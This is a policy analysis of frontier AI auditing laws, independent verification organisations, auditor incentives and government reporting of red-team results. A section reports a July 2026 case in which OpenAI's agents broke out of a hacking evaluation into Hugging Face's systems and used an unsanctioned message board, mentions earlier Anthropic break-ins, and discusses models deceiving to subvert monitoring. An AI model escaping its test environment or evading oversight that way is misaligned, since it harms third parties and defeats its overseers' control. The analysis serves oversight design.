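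If new information overturned an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to issue a supplemental report. It would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The bill doesn't directly require developers to adopt the IVO's recommendations, but Commerce's regulations could.

The IVO would apply an unusual standard. It would accept mitigation that ensures a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. Suppose a model will bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $10 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. But nobody can measure that 1%. The expected loss is $1 billion at 0.1% and $50 billion at 5%, so the verdict depends on a probability over which honest experts could easily differ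 fifty-fold. The standard would also allow more danger from a more useful model. A limit on the risk itself would be easier to apply, though critics would fairly object that it ignores lives a model might save.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model the IVO had verified turned out to lack acceptable mitigation, unless the IVO had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to apply. This gives IVOs a strong incentive to look hard for weaknesses, but also to list every conceivable one, which could make the serious ones hard to find.

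The bill would let victims of a catastrophe sue an independent verification organisation (IVO) only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection from lawsuits, few small firms could get insurance against losses of a billion dollars or more. But an IVO that was merely careless would owe the victims nothing, so its main risk would be losing its licence.

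### California's rules for auditors

Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. According to Mondaq (2026), the laws regulate auditors through a compulsory register and a voluntary state credential, but neither law requires developers to get an audit.

Under California's AB 1405, anyone who offers or conducts a "covered AI audit" in the state must register with the Government Operations Agency from 1 January 2029. The term means an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law, so it would include an outside check of a developer's SB 53 framework. Applicants must describe their services, procedures and certifications. Auditors must keep reports for at least ten years. They may not review their own earlier work or assign an audit to anyone who was materially responsible for its subject at the client within the previous 12 months.

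The legislature weakened AB 1405's rule on auditors taking jobs with their clients. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, according to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor who hopes to work for a client can still write a lenient report and apply for a job as soon as the audit ends.

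The public will be able to report misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants are exempt from some requirements because the state's accountancy board already oversees them.

Under SB 813, the agency can designate auditors with proven expertise in AI risk as independent verification organizations (IVOs). IVOs will have to report annually on their methods, governance and funding. According to the California Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have set up a commission to write minimum compliance standards and more demanding safety standards. Those standards would have given auditors a public basis for judging adequacy. The signed law instead requires applicants to show that they can identify suitable metrics and methods themselves.

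Developers' main reason to hire an IVO is the effect on lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from a model, the fact that the company had an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq says the meaning is unclear but suggests courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. A bad audit might equally help the plaintiff, so the companies that most need an audit have the least reason to buy one. A company would tend to commission an audit when it expected a good result, or to look for a lenient auditor.

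Executive Order N-9-26, which Newsom signed on 18 September, speeds up both laws. The agency must publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and complete its main work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists four changes to state law on which the order also commissioned recommendations. One would put an IVO inside each frontier laboratory, and another would apply IVO standards to the verification of frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. The other two concern an emergency shutdown switch and a wider definition of reportable incidents.

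On 18 November, California released four proposals that *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) calls "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight". The legislature would have to change the law to make any of them binding on developers.

| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | California AB 1405 and SB 813 |
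|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have one | Large developers | Large and very large developers | Very large developers | Nobody |
| Question | Did the developer follow the law's section on frameworks? | Did it follow its own framework? | Are its framework and safeguards adequate? | The client decides |
| Reviewer | Third party that the developer chooses | Third party that the developer chooses | Licensed IVO that the developer retains | Registered auditor, who may also be an IVO |
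| Frequency | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly | Report at least every six months | No schedule |
| Access | Necessary materials | Necessary materials, records, staff and systems | The same, unredacted | By contract |
| First to see the report | Developer | Developer | Developer and Commerce together | Developer |

### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can sign the same statement after doing very different amounts of work, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation, including its computing hardware and its decisions.

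Level 1 matches current best practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. Its near-term goal for the leading companies is level 2, where auditors use more non-public information and rely less on the company's word. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any deception large enough to matter.

Suppose the fictional company trains a new model and announces that it "tested the model before release and found it below threshold". The announcement is based on a biology exam score of 41%, against a threshold of 50%. The company does not mention an earlier run, in which a better search tool raised the score to 54%. The access and working times below are illustrations, not figures from the paper.

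A level 1 auditor has three weeks, the company's test report and access to the model. She repeats the exam with the company's instructions and gets 42%. She can confirm that the published score is about right for the model she received, but she cannot know about the other run or whether customers use the same version.

At level 2 she has three months, internal records and the right to interview staff. An engineer mentions the 54% run, which a manager had dismissed as a trial. She finds it in the logs and concludes that the announcement is misleading. If the manager had deleted the logs and the engineer had kept quiet, she would probably have missed it.

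A level 3 auditor has access all year and checks the company's logs rather than trusting them. For example, she might notice that the evaluation machines were busy for two days when no test was logged. She would ask why, then run the evaluation with search tools she chose herself. The company could still fool her if several departments falsified their records to match.

At level 4 she would need evidence that the company couldn't forge even if its executives and engineers worked together to forge it. Hardware that securely recorded which model ran, and when, might provide that evidence. She could then rule out a hidden test, but she still couldn't show that 200 questions cover what a weapon-maker needs to know, or that nobody will get more out of the model next year.

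The last problem is one reason Brundage and colleagues want every finding to state its assumptions and lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. A finding that a model is "below threshold" would expire as soon as the company gave the model a better search tool. They suggest reviewing governance and other things that change slowly at regular intervals, adding reviews after major releases or incidents, and monitoring the rest automatically.

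Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or certify products, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and Brundage's institute promotes auditing. Their case for more audits therefore deserves some scepticism. Their admission that half of their scale is out of reach is more credible because it runs against that interest.

None of the laws specifies a level. An Illinois audit could fall anywhere from level 1 to level 2, depending on how the auditor and the developer interpret "materials reasonably necessary". A drafter who wants level 2 should write its requirements into the law: interviews without managers present, direct access to the model and its test logs, and the auditor's right to choose what to inspect.

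### How many decisions to check

An auditor can't examine everything, so she samples. Her subject might be release decisions, meaning each decision to release a model, release a modified version or give more people access. If a share *r* of decisions broke the framework's rules and she checks *n* of them at random, the chance that she finds at least one breach is:

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

If 5% of decisions break the rules, an auditor who checks 40 at random has an 87% chance of finding at least one breach (1 − 0.95^40). If only 1% do, the chance falls to 33% (1 − 0.99^40), and she would miss the problem two times out of three. As with the refused requests in the safeguard test, ruling out a 1% rate with 95% confidence takes about 300 decisions with no breaches.

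The formula holds only if she recognises every breach she sees. If she recognises only half of them, the 87% falls to 64%. She also has to draw the sample herself, because a company that chose the 40 files could easily leave out the bad ones, which would make the calculation worthless.

It also assumes a large pool of decisions. A sample of 40 files detects breaches more reliably when the pool is small. If the company made 100 decisions and five broke the rules, a random sample of 40 would include at least one of the five 93% of the time. If only one decision broke the rules, the sample would include it 40% of the time.

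Some breaches are more serious than others. Skipping a form before a minor update matters much less than releasing a model whose safeguards still have two unfixed flaws. The auditor should therefore check every decision to release a new model or to start using one widely inside the company, and sample the rest. There may be only a handful of these major decisions a year. Her report should give the size of the sample and how she drew it. If she samples 40 files and finds no breaches, she can conclude that the breach rate is probably below about 7%.

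### Client-paid auditors

Under each of the laws, the developer hires and presumably pays the auditor. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, but auditors still have an incentive to please the developer. An auditor who hopes to renew a $5 million contract ten times could lose $50 million in future fees by displeasing the client.

Conflicts of interest are an old problem in financial auditing. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for the company. Enron collapsed the next year, and Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The act also required lead audit partners to rotate every five years and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms.

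The best experimental evidence comes from pollution audits. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran a two-year trial with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. Under that system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some measurements. In the second year, they also paid the auditors for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

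The trial tested these changes as a package, so it can't show which had the largest effect. Smoke is also easier to remeasure than a company's safety culture. But compliance with an AI framework often depends on facts that a second auditor can check fairly well, such as whether a test took place before a release.

A mandate could copy the scheme by having developers pay into a fund and having the regulator assign each one an auditor from a qualified list, after both sides have had a chance to declare conflicts of interest. The FRONTIER Act already contains a version of the repeat measurements, by letting the Under Secretary order extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. Ordering these for a random sample every year, and not only when officials become suspicious, would give every IVO a reason to be accurate.

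Rotating audit firms is a weaker remedy. The European Union generally makes listed companies change audit firms after ten years, but a new auditor takes time to learn how a client works. Carcello and Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent financial reporting was more likely in the first three years of an auditor's tenure. With so few AI auditors, changing the lead auditor every few years makes more sense than changing the firm.

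Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the accounting board. It would be a non-profit that could revoke accreditation, and the government would have to approve its standards. The accounting board's record is a reason to want such a body, but also a reason not to expect too much from it. The board's staff estimated that in about 46% of the audits inspected in 2023, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. That figure overstates the average because the board tends to select riskier audits, but the problem was still not rare after twenty years of inspections.

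### Too few firms, and box-ticking

If ten developers each needed eight auditors for three months a year, and five of the ten also needed a permanent team of twelve to assess adequacy, the work would require the equivalent of 80 full-time specialists. That is a small number compared with the accounting profession, but these specialists must understand both frontier models and audit evidence, and the developers and the government also want to hire them.

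The FRONTIER Act allows for a shortage of IVOs by delaying the IVO duty until a year after Commerce licenses the first one "with capacity to accept an engagement". If no suitable firm applied, the duty would never begin. IVOs could subcontract parts of an assessment, so a firm strong on governance could hire virologists for the biology. The bill would also have Congress's audit office report each year on the number of IVOs and their independence.

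Opponents argue that the shortage is a reason to wait. Citizen Portal reports that the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature", arguing that AI auditing lacks objective standards and that a register without such standards would spread doubtful audits. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which supports the bill, replied that businesses wouldn't work without audited financial statements.

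The Chamber is right that registration could make a weak auditor look official. But its objection is stronger against assessments of adequacy than against compliance audits, which measure a developer against its own framework. AI auditors don't have decades of accounting rules to rely on, as financial auditors do, though accountants developed many of those rules in response to failed audits. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois law and both California laws, according to MLex (2026). Their support makes it hard to argue that audits are unworkable for the leading companies, although it might also mean that they expect the audits to be easy.

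Audits are more likely to fail by becoming a formality. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants that for years filled its products with cheap industrial silicone. The certifier checked documents and announced its visits in advance, so PIP had time to hide the evidence. European regulators later required unannounced visits to makers of medical devices.

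An AI auditor could make the same mistake by only checking that every form is signed. This is less likely if the law lets her visit without notice and if she traces a few model releases from the first test to the final decision. A vague framework makes the mistake more likely, because it gives her little to check except paperwork such as meeting minutes.

### Protecting secrets

Developers worry that auditors will leak trade secrets or become an easy target for spies. The danger is real, particularly if one firm audits several rivals and stores their secrets together. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and the specialists who test their computer security. The comparison is more reassuring about trade secrets than about model weights, which a thief could use immediately.

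Auditors seldom need to remove sensitive material. They can test a model on the developer's machines and leave the weights there, and the developer can limit access to the most dangerous biological results to one or two people with special training. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both allow such restrictions.

A developer could also use security as an excuse to limit an auditor's access. A ban on taking notes protects a list of laboratory methods, but it makes it much harder for the auditor to prove later what she saw. A good compromise is to let her keep full working papers in a locked room at the company, where officials can inspect them. For IVO assessments, the FRONTIER Act requires the report to describe any material limit on access. The bill's compliance audit and the Illinois law should have the same rule.

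### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can see decisions as people make them, while a yearly auditor has to reconstruct them later. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, ANI reported. Newsom's order, which proposed putting IVOs in the laboratories, followed within a week.

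Embedding evaluators in a company is most useful for internal deployment, which outsiders otherwise hear about late or never. An evaluator on site could watch a training run, attend the meeting on whether to give a model internet access, and notice when a planned test is dropped from the schedule. She could also ask an engineer about a strange result the same afternoon, before anyone had prepared an answer.

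She might also come to sympathise with her hosts. After a year of shared lunches, she may accept that a launch can't wait because she likes the people there and understands why it matters to them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants but limits how long each can stay at one site. It also pays the inspectors itself and can order a plant to act on what they find.

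A voluntary evaluator has that support only if the company grants it. The company could choose the evaluator, decide which meetings she can attend, stop her from publishing and end the arrangement after an unwelcome report. A serious pledge would therefore specify her access in advance, let her contact the board and the government without permission, and require the company to explain publicly why it removed her if it did so. The California proposal could set these terms by law, since the evaluator would come from an IVO that the state can suspend.

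An outside expert who has advised a company on a test all year is badly placed to audit it at the end of the year, so she shouldn't be the company's only outside check. A separate team should do the annual audit and use her notes as part of the evidence.

### Researchers without a contract

Many people who test AI models, including academics, journalists and hobbyists, have no agreement with the developer. They use the same product as everyone else, so they can't inspect training records or switch off the safeguards. But no company chooses them or approves their conclusions, and there are many of them, which helps in the search for unusual attacks.

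Outside testers also run legal risks. If a graduate student sends 2,000 dangerous requests to a chatbot to measure how often it refuses, she has probably broken the terms of service. The company may close her account, which would end the study. It might also threaten to sue her under laws against computer intrusion or against bypassing technical protections. Such a suit might well fail, but few students could afford to defend against it.

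The Illinois law lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state, but it protects only certain employees of the developer from retaliation. The FRONTIER Act would shield licensed IVOs from most lawsuits, but its verification provisions contain no similar protection for unaffiliated researchers. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. The policy doesn't prevent companies from suing, and it may not cover research into whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice, because that isn't a security flaw in the usual sense.

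Longpre and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers promise not to sue over good-faith research (a legal safe harbour) and protect researchers' accounts from suspension (a technical one). Brundage and colleagues also want safe harbours for research and auditing, provided that people follow established good practice. They warn against creating a liability gap, in which nobody is held responsible for harm.

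A statute could protect a researcher who tests only her own accounts, avoids other people's data, stops before she harms anyone and tells the developer privately before she publishes. If she discovers a working method for making a pathogen, she should be able to send it to a government office and publish only that the safeguards failed. The protection should not depend on having a university post, since many good testers don't have one.

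Companies object that malicious users will claim to be researchers. Some will, and a developer can't judge a stranger's motives from a list of dangerous questions. Registering studies beforehand with an independent body would help the developer tell a registered researcher's requests from an attacker's. Researchers who didn't register could still be protected from lawsuits, but the company might suspend their accounts while it checked.

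## Reporting red-team results to government

Most of what testers learn about a model stays inside the company that built it. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, proposed a rule that would have required developers to report some of these findings to the government regularly. The rule never took effect, but it would have required more disclosure to officials than any American law now in force. The comments on the proposal cover most of the arguments that anyone drafting a similar rule will meet today.

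### The Commerce proposal

BIS based the rule on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president collect information about industries that matter to national defence. The Federal Register notice therefore treats dangerous AI abilities as a military planning problem. Manufacturers were building AI into weapons and surveillance equipment, so officials needed to know how reliable and secure the models were. Officials also had to prepare for adversaries who might use the same models.

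The process would have had four steps:

1. On a fixed date each quarter, a company would email BIS if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one in the next six months. Owners of very large computing clusters would do the same.
2. BIS would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. The company would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to answer any follow-up questions.
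4. A company with nothing new to report would confirm this each quarter, and could stop after seven such quarters in a row.

The questions had to cover training plans, protection of the model weights, red-team results and any other information about risks to safety or national security. The company also had to describe what it had done about the red-team results. BIS could ask about other subjects. In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, Bullock (2024) pointed out how broad this power was and argued that officials would learn which information they needed by using it.

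Like the 2023 order, the proposed rule did not require anyone to test. BIS might have asked a company with no results why it had none, but the rule gave officials no grounds to penalise the company for not testing.

The Defense Production Act bans officials from disclosing this kind of information unless the president determines that withholding it would harm national defence. The proposal didn't specify which other agencies could see the answers.

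Bullock expected BIS to adopt some version of the rule soon, unless the next administration changed course. The new administration changed course on its first day, when Executive Order 14148 revoked the 2023 order (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). A separate freeze stopped agencies from issuing new rules until a Trump appointee had reviewed them (Covington, 2025). Neither measure changed the Defense Production Act, so a later president could try again as long as Congress keeps the act in force.

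### What the commenters wanted

Few commenters rejected mandatory reporting outright. Bullock found that none of the leading AI companies that commented objected to it in principle. They and their trade associations mostly disputed the details.

One dispute was about timing. SIIA (2024), a software trade association, and CCIA (2024), which represents computer and internet companies, wanted reports once or twice a year. CCIA also asked for 60 days to answer questions. Anthropic preferred twice a year, while the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) would accept only an annual report. But Chaudhry (2024), writing for the Future of Life Institute in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, argued that companies should report unforeseen dangerous abilities within a week of discovering them. MIRI's *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024), from a research institute that studies the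 dangers of advanced AI, also favoured prompt reports of surprises, and suggested matching the routine schedule to the usual length of a large training run.

A law could reconcile these positions by requiring routine reports twice a year and quick notice of anything alarming. The Chamber's proposal for annual reports is the weakest, because a company could start and finish a training run between reports.

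All three business groups thought BIS's estimate of about 330 hours of work a year for each company was too low. They are probably right, since the Chamber lists infrastructure, testing, forecasting and legal teams that would have to contribute. But none of the three gave its own figure.

There was more agreement about security. SIIA objected to sending sensitive files by email, especially if the password followed in a second message to the same inbox. METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) supported the rule but asked for end-to-end encryption and guidelines on how BIS would share what it received. The business groups also wanted an explicit exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The Defense Production Act's ban on disclosure would probably have been enough to refuse such requests, but adding one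 sentence to the rule could have removed the doubt.

The sharpest disagreement was about how much to report. METR noted that the proposal's introduction named specific hazards, including biological weapons, software exploits and self-replication, but the text of the rule left them out. It wanted the rule to cover them where the developer "has conducted relevant evaluations", so METR's version wouldn't have required any testing either. It also objected to a phrase about mitigations that "improve performance" on red-team tests. If a test measures how well a model helps with biological weapons, better performance means a more dangerous model.

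Chaudhry wanted raw data, including results that companies might discard as outliers. If a model refused 997 of 1,000 dangerous requests, a company could report a 99.7% refusal rate and omit that one of the other three answers was a complete working method. He also wanted anonymous profiles of the testers, with their expertise and financial ties, because a failure to find dangerous answers is weak evidence that a model is safe if the testers know little virology.

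SIIA feared that so much data would overwhelm BIS and asked it to collect only what national security required. OpenAI's comment, as Bullock summarises it, similarly asked for "standardized" information. But SIIA also wanted companies to be able to explain their answers, and warned BIS not to expect outside evaluators to decide whether a model was fit for release, because they usually can't judge that from one set of tests.

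The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, saw value in the data but thought the rule was a poor fit for open-source projects. Volunteers in several countries may build a model together, and it isn't obvious which of them should answer a question about who owns the weights.

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, called for BIS to withdraw the rule, arguing that AI was not an emergency and that the government was misusing emergency powers. Bullock replied that the act defines national defence very broadly and that BIS had used the same power to survey the AI industry in 1994. He conceded that earlier surveys were mostly one-off, whereas reporting under this rule would have continued indefinitely. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the rule and urged Congress to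 authorise the reports explicitly. Explicit authorisation would have answered the libertarian objection. It would also have made reporting a statutory duty, which a new president couldn't have ended by revoking an order.

### What developers must report now

| Duty | Content | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, internal use | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
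| California, incidents | Date, short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| California, imminent danger | The incident | An authority that can respond, such as the police | 24 hours after discovery |
| New York, incidents | Same items as California | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |
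| EU, model report | Evaluation results and methods, risk analysis, safeguards, and why the risk is acceptable | The Commission's AI Office | By release, with a short delay possible |
| EU, serious incidents | What happened and possible corrective measures | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; the Code of Practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

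According to the CalMatters legislative digest, California's reporting duty on internal use covers "any assessment of catastrophic risk". This leaves a smaller version of the gap in the Commerce proposal, because the developer decides how thorough the assessment is and sends only a summary. The fictional company whose model scored 61% on the biology exam could write that the model "may offer some assistance in one domain" and that mitigations were in place. An official would have to guess the score and might never learn about the two holes the company hadn't closed.

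California's deadlines for reporting incidents include one of fifteen days, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute. That is a long time if other developers run similar tests every week. New York's deadline is shorter, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a memo in which Governor Hochul says it runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A company that investigated for a month before reaching a conclusion might still report on time. The deadline would be much harder to exploit if it ran from when the developer had reasonable grounds to suspect an incident.

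The items IRMI lists for a New York report would fit on one page. A short form is sensible for a first warning, as long as officials can ask for more. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the new office can make rules, so it could require a fuller follow-up report without new legislation, if the courts accept that reading of its powers.

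The EU's model report comes closest to what BIS wanted. A company that has signed the Code of Practice must send its evaluation results and samples of the model's outputs, so that officials can form their own view. Both European duties apply only to models with systemic risk.

These reports are mostly secret. The AI Act requires European officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. California exempts the reports from public-records requests, and its Office of Emergency Services must limit access to reports on internal use to staff with "a specific need to know". California will publish anonymous totals in a yearly report to the legislature. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the office's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, so the public doesn't yet know how many incidents developers have reported.

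### Whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable

California's law was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, but its definition of a critical safety incident fits the case badly. It covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
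3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

The breach killed or injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth item could apply. A regulator could argue that the agents subverted OpenAI's controls by deception when they used an unsanctioned message board. OpenAI could reply that the agents had found an open channel and deceived nobody, or that the breach didn't make a catastrophe materially more likely. The exception for evaluations is a weaker defence because the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception.

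The first item has a similar weakness. If a spy copied a model's weights, the theft would not be a reportable incident until someone got hurt.

The EU Code does better because its reporting timetable covers serious cybersecurity breaches, such as theft of model weights and cyberattacks. OpenAI signed the Code, so it would probably have had to report within five days of learning that its model was involved. That is less certain if the model was not yet on the EU market. The breach may not have met the AI Act's own definition of a serious incident, which requires serious harm, for instance to health, property or critical infrastructure.

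The table counts from 20 July, when OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers. The New York row is hypothetical because the state's law, whose definitions closely follow California's, doesn't take effect until January 2027. The two Commerce rows are also hypothetical.

| Rule | Would it cover the breach? | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| California | Doubtful | 4 August |
| New York | Doubtful | 23 July, or later if OpenAI took time to reach a determination |
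| EU Code of Practice | Probably | 25 July |
| Commerce proposal | Only if BIS asked a question that covered it | Around mid-August, after the July notification |
| Commerce proposal with the Future of Life Institute's one-week rule | Probably, as an unforeseen ability | 27 July |

A better definition would depend on what the model did, regardless of the run's purpose. It could cover any case where a model gets past an access control, or runs code without permission, on a system outside its test environment. This would include all the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July, but not cases where a model merely opened the wrong web page. It would also include near misses, where a model gets out but does no damage. In a September 2026 order, Newsom asked for recommendations on widening California's definition, so the state may soon address some of these problems.

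### What officials can do with reports

Officials can use a report to warn other companies. The earliest of Anthropic's break-ins happened in April, three months before the attack on Hugging Face. If Anthropic had noticed and reported it at the time, officials could have told every developer to check the isolation of its cyber tests. Companies can warn each other directly, but a developer may hesitate to describe a failure to its competitors and may not know which of them are running similar tests.

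Governments can also use test results to prepare defences. If several models begin to help novices with the same step in making a pathogen, health officials could buy the relevant vaccine, and companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen their orders more carefully. The Commerce Department similarly proposed collecting red-team results to decide whether the government needed to invest in counteracting the dangers. A published summary is usually too vague to guide such decisions.

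Reports from several companies can show which dangers are growing, but only if their scores are comparable. A score of 60% on a biology exam is much less alarming if the model had five attempts at each question instead of one. METR therefore wanted companies to report their methods along with the scores, including the time and tools they gave the model. In its comment, METR suggested specific benchmarks for biology, hacking and self-replication, as well as human uplift trials. It expected BIS to replace these tests as better ones appeared.

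### What reporting can cost

A database of successful attacks on every leading model would be very valuable to a criminal or a foreign intelligence service. SIIA mentioned recent breaches of government data, and suggested that BIS might copy a submission portal run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Intruders had broken into another of that agency's systems in January 2024, one that held security plans for chemical plants. The agency found no evidence that they took anything, but if the government's own cybersecurity agency can be breached, so can a state emergency office. Officials should therefore store working attack methods only if they need them.

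A detailed report can reveal trade secrets, such as how a company trains its models and when it plans to release the next one. Confidentiality rules address much of this risk, but an official who leaves for a competitor may still remember what the report said.

Reports can also end up in court. An exemption from public-records requests doesn't stop a plaintiff's lawyer from demanding the report as evidence, and a sentence such as "the red team found nine working methods" would be very damaging before a jury. Companies know this, and it affects what they write. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than sixty people who deal with cyberattacks on companies, and found that lawyers often told investigators not to put their recommendations in writing. This protected the companies in court, but it also meant they learned less from the attacks. An AI developer might likewise have its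 staff discuss a bad result by telephone, leaving no written record to consult later.

A government may receive more red-team results than its staff can read. If 20 models a year each undergo 20 evaluations, with 200 questions and five attempts at each, their developers will produce 400,000 answers. At two minutes an answer, reading them all would take more than 13,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for seven or eight people. Transcripts of agents that work for hours are far longer. Ziosi and her co-authors also worry that a government may receive too little information. They want California to ensure that it receives enough on serious incidents, and they say that how the state sorts this information is one of the early choices that will shape how it manages risk.

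### When reporting discourages testing

The most serious cost is that a duty to report results can persuade a company not to produce any. Suppose a test costs a developer $2 million and has a 20% chance of finding a danger. Finding it is worth $30 million to the developer, which can fix the model before the danger ruins a launch or hurts a customer. (All the figures are invented.) The expected gain from testing is:

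0.2 × $30 million − $2 million = $4 million

The developer will run the test without any law. Now suppose a law requires it to report what it finds, and reporting a danger costs it $25 million. Of that, $10 million comes from delay while officials ask questions, $10 million from lawsuits that use the report as evidence, and $5 million from leaks. The expected gain becomes:

0.2 × ($30 million − $25 million) − $2 million = −$1 million

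If nobody makes the developer test, it is better off not looking. Testing pays only while a report costs less than $20 million.

Adding a duty to test solves half the problem, because the developer can no longer skip the test but can still run a bad one. A token test that costs $200,000 and has a 1% chance of finding the danger would lose the developer $150,000 on average, compared with a $1 million loss on the thorough test.

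Confidentiality and limited immunity lower the cost of reporting. If good security prevents leaks and the law bars plaintiffs from using the report as evidence, reporting a danger costs only the $10 million from delay, and the thorough test is again worth running.

| Rule | Cost of reporting a danger | Gain from thorough test | Gain from token test | Developer's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
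| No duties | None | $4 million | $0.1 million | Thorough test |
| Duty to report | $25 million | −$1 million | −$0.15 million | No test |
| Duties to test and report | $25 million | −$1 million | −$0.15 million | Token test |
| Duty to report, with confidentiality and limited immunity | $10 million | $2 million | None | Thorough test |

A duty to test is still needed even with the protection in the last row, because some developers gain less from finding a danger. If a finding were worth only $12 million, the developer would lose $1.6 million on the thorough test even with full protection. The danger to other people could be just as great, since the calculation counts only the developer's gains and losses. A mandate therefore needs a duty to test, minimum standards for the test and some protection for the report.

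The developer could also test and hide what it finds. If it has a 30% chance of getting caught and would then pay $50 million, hiding a danger costs $15 million on average. That is less than the $25 million cost of an unprotected report but more than the $10 million cost of a protected one. Chaudhry's proposed confidential channel for employees to contact BIS would make hidden results more likely to come out. If it doubled the chance of detection to 60%, hiding would cost $30 million on average, more than even an unprotected report. But without a duty to test, the developer would then avoid testing.

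Immunity has to be narrow. It should keep the report itself out of court but let plaintiffs use the developer's ordinary test logs and emails. It shouldn't protect a developer that reports a danger and then releases the model without fixing it. Otherwise, a developer could file a report to escape liability for harm it expects to cause.

### Lessons from aviation and cybersecurity

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport after its crew misunderstood an instruction to descend, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and nearly hit the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

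The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots didn't trust an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. It removes names before sharing the reports. The FAA generally waives its penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days, though this doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA has since received around two million reports.

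Denmark offers better evidence that these protections matter. In 2001 it required air traffic controllers to report incidents, kept their reports confidential and protected those who reported from punishment. Controllers who failed to report could still be penalised. According to Nørbjerg (2003), reports rose from about 15 in the year before the change to 980 in the year after. Actual incidents are unlikely to have risen that much, so most of the increase must have come from events that controllers would previously have kept to themselves. The figures don't show how much of the increase was due to immunity and how much to compulsion.

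Aviation is an easier case than AI in some ways. A pilot who reports a mistake protects her licence and gives no secrets to a rival, while an AI company may have billions of dollars at stake in a launch. Pilots also report types of mistake that experts already understand. But the Danish reform combined a duty to report with protection, as the numerical example supports, and it worked after a duty alone apparently hadn't.

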